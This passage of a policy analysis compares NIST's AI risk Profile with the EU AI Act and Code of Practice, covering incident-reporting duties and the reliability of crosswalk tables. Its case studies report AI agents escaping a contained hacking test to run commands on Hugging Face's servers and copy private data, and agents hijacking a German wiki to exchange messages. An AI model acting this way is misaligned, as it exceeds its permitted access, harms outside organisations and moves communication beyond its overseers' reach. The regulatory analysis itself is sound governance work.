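- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI notified Hugging Face and told the public.
- 31 July: European Commission officials said that OpenAI had briefed them, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.
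- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

If the Code's five-day deadline applied, the five days began no later than 20 July, so OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by 25 July. The officials' statement of 31 July shows that the Commission knew about the incident by then, but not whether OpenAI met the deadline or filed a formal report.

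The deadline also did not speed up detection. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, eight days before the alert. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Recital (j) of the Code states that the relevant information is often scattered or lost by the time a company learns of a serious incident, so companies should track it beforehand.

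OpenAI's public response covered much of what NIST suggests. The Profile recommends telling affected parties about incidents (GV-2.1-001), recording near misses (MG-4.3-002) and reviewing the response afterwards (MG-4.3-001). For reports to authorities, it refers companies to existing law (MG-4.3-003), and it was unclear what American law required in this case.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term in the same way. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" that the breach qualified, because three of the four categories require actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI had designed its test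 to elicit hacking, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applied.

### Whether the duty covers a model in testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

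OpenAI has said that an internal research model it never intended to release was mainly responsible for the incident. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption for testing before release probably puts the incident outside the reporting regime. The exception for real-world testing may not change that, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition fits a planned exercise much better than an escape.

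GPT-5.6 Sol complicates this argument. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that Sol has been released in Europe, so its provider must report serious incidents. Under the Code's glossary, a version with fewer safeguards is still the same model. OpenAI could reply that Sol played a smaller part. By OpenAI's account, the internal model drove the main intrusion, while Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

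Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Their conclusion about this incident is persuasive because it involved Sol, a released model, and the exemption for work before release fits such a model badly. The case for a legal duty to report would be much weaker if the internal model alone had entered Hugging Face's systems.

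The Code may cover more incidents than the Act does. Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under recital (a) includes development before a model goes on the market. This suggests the Code covers incidents with unreleased models, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. MLex reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to update the law to cover models in testing.

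### How OpenAI and the Commission have acted since

OpenAI did file an incident report in a different case, after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The agents made about 18,000 posts over two months in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires.

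The wiki case also shows a gap in the deadlines. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and Measure 9.3 has no category for a model that merely behaves in a way its developer did not intend. A company can treat such an event as a near miss. Under the Code, companies should consider near misses when they update their risk assessments, but a near miss alone does not require an incident report.

In another case, the "RubyGems" incident, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had not filed a formal report when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article notes that the Act is not fully clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

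Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had since sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Its questions concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree over whether the Act covers these incidents. The requests may therefore lead to the first official answer on whether it covers models that escape during testing.

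## Published crosswalks and how far they can be trusted

Crosswalks are tables that match the provisions of one framework to those of another. In June 2026, NIST's catalogue of crosswalks had none between the Profile and the Code. A company that already follows the Profile and wants to know how much of that work counts in the EU can compare the two indirectly through other tables, but a match in those tables often shows only that two provisions share a topic, so meeting one may not satisfy the other.

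### How experts make a crosswalk

NIST published its mapping method in February 2024 as Internal Report 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) designed the method for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other subjects.

The mapper first writes down who will use the table and why, which kinds of provision it compares, in which direction, and how exhaustive it will be. The mapper then chooses a way of describing relationships between provisions, compares them in pairs, and records the reason for each match. Other experts should review a sample early on to reduce the effect of one person's bias.

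The simplest kind of table records only that two provisions have some relationship, so its users still have to read both texts to find out what it is. The set-theory method adds one of five labels:

- **Equal:** both provisions have the same content, though not necessarily the same words.
- **Subset of:** the second provision contains everything in the first, and more.
- **Superset of:** the first provision contains everything in the second, and more.
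- **Intersects with:** the two overlap, but each has content that the other lacks.
- **No relationship:** the two do not overlap.

Each label also needs a rationale. A syntactic rationale is based on the provisions' wording, a semantic one on their meaning, and a functional one on the results of carrying them out. The label can depend on which rationale is used. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework have almost identical provisions on managing identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The provisions intersect syntactically, and they are semantically equal if the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

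Scarfone and colleagues recommend using set theory to compare similar texts, such as two versions of one standard, where few pairs of provisions overlap only in part. They also describe a "supportive" style, which records whether one provision helps to achieve another and whether it is a necessary part, a prerequisite or just one way of doing so. This style suits the Profile and the Code better because neither text derives from the other.

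### What NIST lists

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page had twelve entries on 27 June 2026, only one of them for the Profile. That entry, from May 2025, matches the Profile's suggested actions to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The only entry on EU law, from January 2023, relates the AI RMF to the proposed AI Act. The EU had not yet settled what are now Articles 53 and 55, so the entry is of little use to a model provider.

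NIST says that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the crosswalk or that either document comprehensively covers the other. Its staff check that the other document is free to use, and that the crosswalk is not an advertisement and reflects the AI RMF accurately. The published conditions do not require the crosswalk to reflect the other document accurately.

IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists only pairs of reference numbers, without labels or reasons. It maps fifteen of the Profile's actions to the same AI Verify item, Accountability 9.5.4. These actions include GV-4.3-002, on the contents of incident reports, and GV-2.1-003, on the skills of the people who respond to incidents. A company that has met item 9.5.4 cannot tell from the table which of the fifteen actions it has completed.

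### Routes through a third framework

The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and compliance controls, could help link the NIST and EU sides because it has tables for both. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) matches the Profile to the catalogue, and its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) does the same for the final Act. Both are dated 27 March 2026 and use the labels from NIST's method.

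The labels are less informative than they look. Four of the Profile's Govern provisions have no counterpart. Among the matches for the rest, none is "equal", eight are "subset of" and all the others are "intersects with", a label that Scarfone and her co-authors want used rarely in such tables.

Joining the two tables creates a further problem. Secure Controls Framework labels GV-1.3-003, the plan to test models for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities, as a subset of its general control on AI testing, with the top strength of 10. Secure Controls Framework gives the same label and strength to Article 60(1) of the AI Act, which covers real-world trials of high-risk systems. A user who followed the chain would match a weapons test to the rules for trying out, say, recruitment software. In set notation, where A is the NIST action, B the general control and C the EU article:

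A ⊆ B and C ⊆ B do not imply that A ∩ C contains anything

Two provisions can both fall under "testing" and have nothing else in common. The label "intersects with" is no more reliable for linking two provisions through a third, because A and C can overlap with different parts of B without overlapping with each other.

The first half of the chain is also doubtful. The general control does not mention weapons, so a company could run a respectable testing programme under it without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

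*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is closer in subject. This guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, is mainly for developers of large, advanced models. Version 1.1 incorporates actions from the NIST Profile and covers loss of control, which NIST left out. A companion document maps the guidance to the final AI Act. But this version dates from January 2025, six months before the final Code, so a signatory would still have to match the guidance to the Code's measures.

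### Comparing the Code with company practice

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the Code's third draft with what companies had already published. The draft's Safety and Security section had 16 commitments. For each measure, they looked for relevant passages in documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The documents included model cards, which describe a model and its tests, and frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage severe risks.

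Stelling and colleagues found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures in the draft. This suggests that much of the draft described things the industry had already said it did or would do. The quotations are weaker evidence of what companies do, since a company can publish a policy and not follow it. Stelling and colleagues also state that their report does not indicate legal compliance. The final version of the chapter has ten commitments instead of the draft's 16, so anyone using the comparison today must also match the draft's measures to the final ones.

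### One row worked in full

Incident reports are a good test because both texts list what a report should contain. NIST gives nine example fields in GV-4.3-002, and Measure 9.2 of the Code lists nine kinds of information.

| Field suggested in GV-4.3-002 | Information under Measure 9.2 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| System ID | Model involved | Partial |
| System or source | Model involved | Close |
| Date of incident | Start and end dates | Close |
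| Impacts | Resulting harm | Close |
| Stakeholders impacted | Victim or affected group | Close |
| Description | Chain of events; material showing the model's involvement | Partial |
| Title | None | None |
| Reporter | None | None |
| Data reported | None | None |
| None | Company's response | None |
| None | Action the company recommends to the authorities | None |
| None | Root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any failed safeguards | None |
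| None | Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | None |

(Harm and victims form a single item in Measure 9.2.)

On a semantic comparison the right label is "intersects with". The two lists share the basic facts of an incident, NIST adds some clerical fields, and the Code adds analysis. The label is correct, but a compliance officer would also need to know several things that it leaves out:

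- **Recipient:** NIST names none. A signatory reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- **Deadline:** NIST sets none. A signatory has between two and fifteen days for its first report, depending on the harm.
- **Trigger:** NIST leaves the organisation to decide what to report. The Code's duty concerns serious incidents.
- **Duty:** NIST's list begins with "such as" and is voluntary. The Code's list is a commitment, backed by the binding duty in Article 55.

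A company could design an excellent form, never send it to anyone, and still have done everything that GV-4.3-002 suggests.

The supportive style would be more useful here. It would show GV-4.3-002 as one way of achieving part of Measure 9.2, since a ready-made form helps a company report quickly. The recipient and deadline would still have to go in a separate column.

The published table maps the same action less precisely. The Secure Controls Framework links it to four controls and labels every link "intersects with". It gives serious incident reporting a strength of 5 and event logging an 8, although the event-logging control has little to do with the fields of an incident report. That control covers recording which database a system searched and who verified a match, and its wording closely follows the AI Act's rules for remote biometric identification.

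### What a coverage percentage measures

Some claims about crosswalks reduce the whole comparison to one number, such as the share of EU requirements that a NIST user supposedly already meets. The calculation is simple:

coverage = matched provisions ÷ all provisions in the chosen document

The overlap percentage depends on which document is the denominator and how strictly the mapper reads it, even when the company's paperwork is the same. In the row above, six of NIST's nine fields (67%) have at least a partial counterpart in the Code, and five of the Code's nine items (56%) have one in the NIST list. A stricter mapper might decide that a general "description" does not cover material showing the model's involvement, which would lower the second figure to 44%.

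The effect grows when the documents differ in length. Article 53 has four duties and the Profile has 212 suggested actions. GV-1.1-001 recommends aligning development with copyright law, so a generous mapper could match it to the duty to have a copyright policy. With one such match for each of the other three duties, the mapper could report 100% coverage of Article 53 using only about 2% of the Profile's actions.

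The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes figures that are easy to misread in this way. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a catalogue of security controls for cloud-based AI with mappings to the Profile and the AI Act. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) compares each control with the Act's articles, recitals and annexes, and marks the coverage as full, partial or absent. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, gives these results for the latest version, which has 247 controls:

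| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF and the Profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |
| AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |

Each row adds up to 247, so the percentages are shares of the controls in the matrix. The 20% means that the Act fully covers a fifth of the Alliance's controls, not that a company using the matrix meets a fifth of the Act. Bregkou considers the NIST gaps expected because the matrix includes subjects, such as data-centre security, that NIST covers in other publications.

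The figures also do not show how much of the Act a NIST user meets. NIST fully covers 18 controls and the Act 50, but anywhere from none to 18 could be covered by both. The accompanying star ratings depend partly on judgement, too. The AI Act has a full gap for 34% of the controls and gets three stars out of five, while AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, has a full gap for 42% and gets four, because most of its omissions are deliberate.

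A better denominator would not solve the deeper problem. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, calls the usual control-by-control crosswalks incomplete and in places misleading, because the AI Act and the AI RMF differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they define risk. Better vocabulary cannot remove those differences. A percentage also gives every row the same weight, so loss of control would count as one missing row, although every signatory of the Safety and Security chapter must assess it. Nor does a high percentage mean compliance, since a company that met 80% of Article 55's requirements would still be in breach of it.

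### Where crosswalks help

Crosswalks are much more reliable for finding evidence that a company can reuse. A developer that has documented its model under MS-2.9-002 can use those notes to fill in much of the Code's Model Documentation Form. Without a crosswalk, its legal team might commission the same work again. Dhiman proposes a single library of controls and evidence, but would judge risk separately under each framework. The proposal is still conceptual, and its two worked examples are high-risk systems for clinical decisions and credit scoring, not general-purpose models.

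Test results are harder to reuse than descriptions, because a result may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, link evaluation results to governance texts, including EU requirements, and add checks on whether the evaluation itself was valid and reproducible. This comes closer to the Code's quality conditions than matching two headings about testing does. They do not intend the framework to replace a legal conformity assessment and have not yet validated it across real deployments.

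The empty cells in a crosswalk can be as useful as the matches. In the worked row, four items have no NIST counterpart, so a company would need to add them to its incident form before relying on it in Europe. Close comparison can also expose unclear drafting. For example, NIST's field "Data reported" may be a typo for "date reported", which would make more sense next to "Date of incident".

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could use a crosswalk for the point-by-point comparison that the Commission suggests. The provider would need to cite the Code's final text and attach evidence for each match, because the AI Office will assess the measures themselves.
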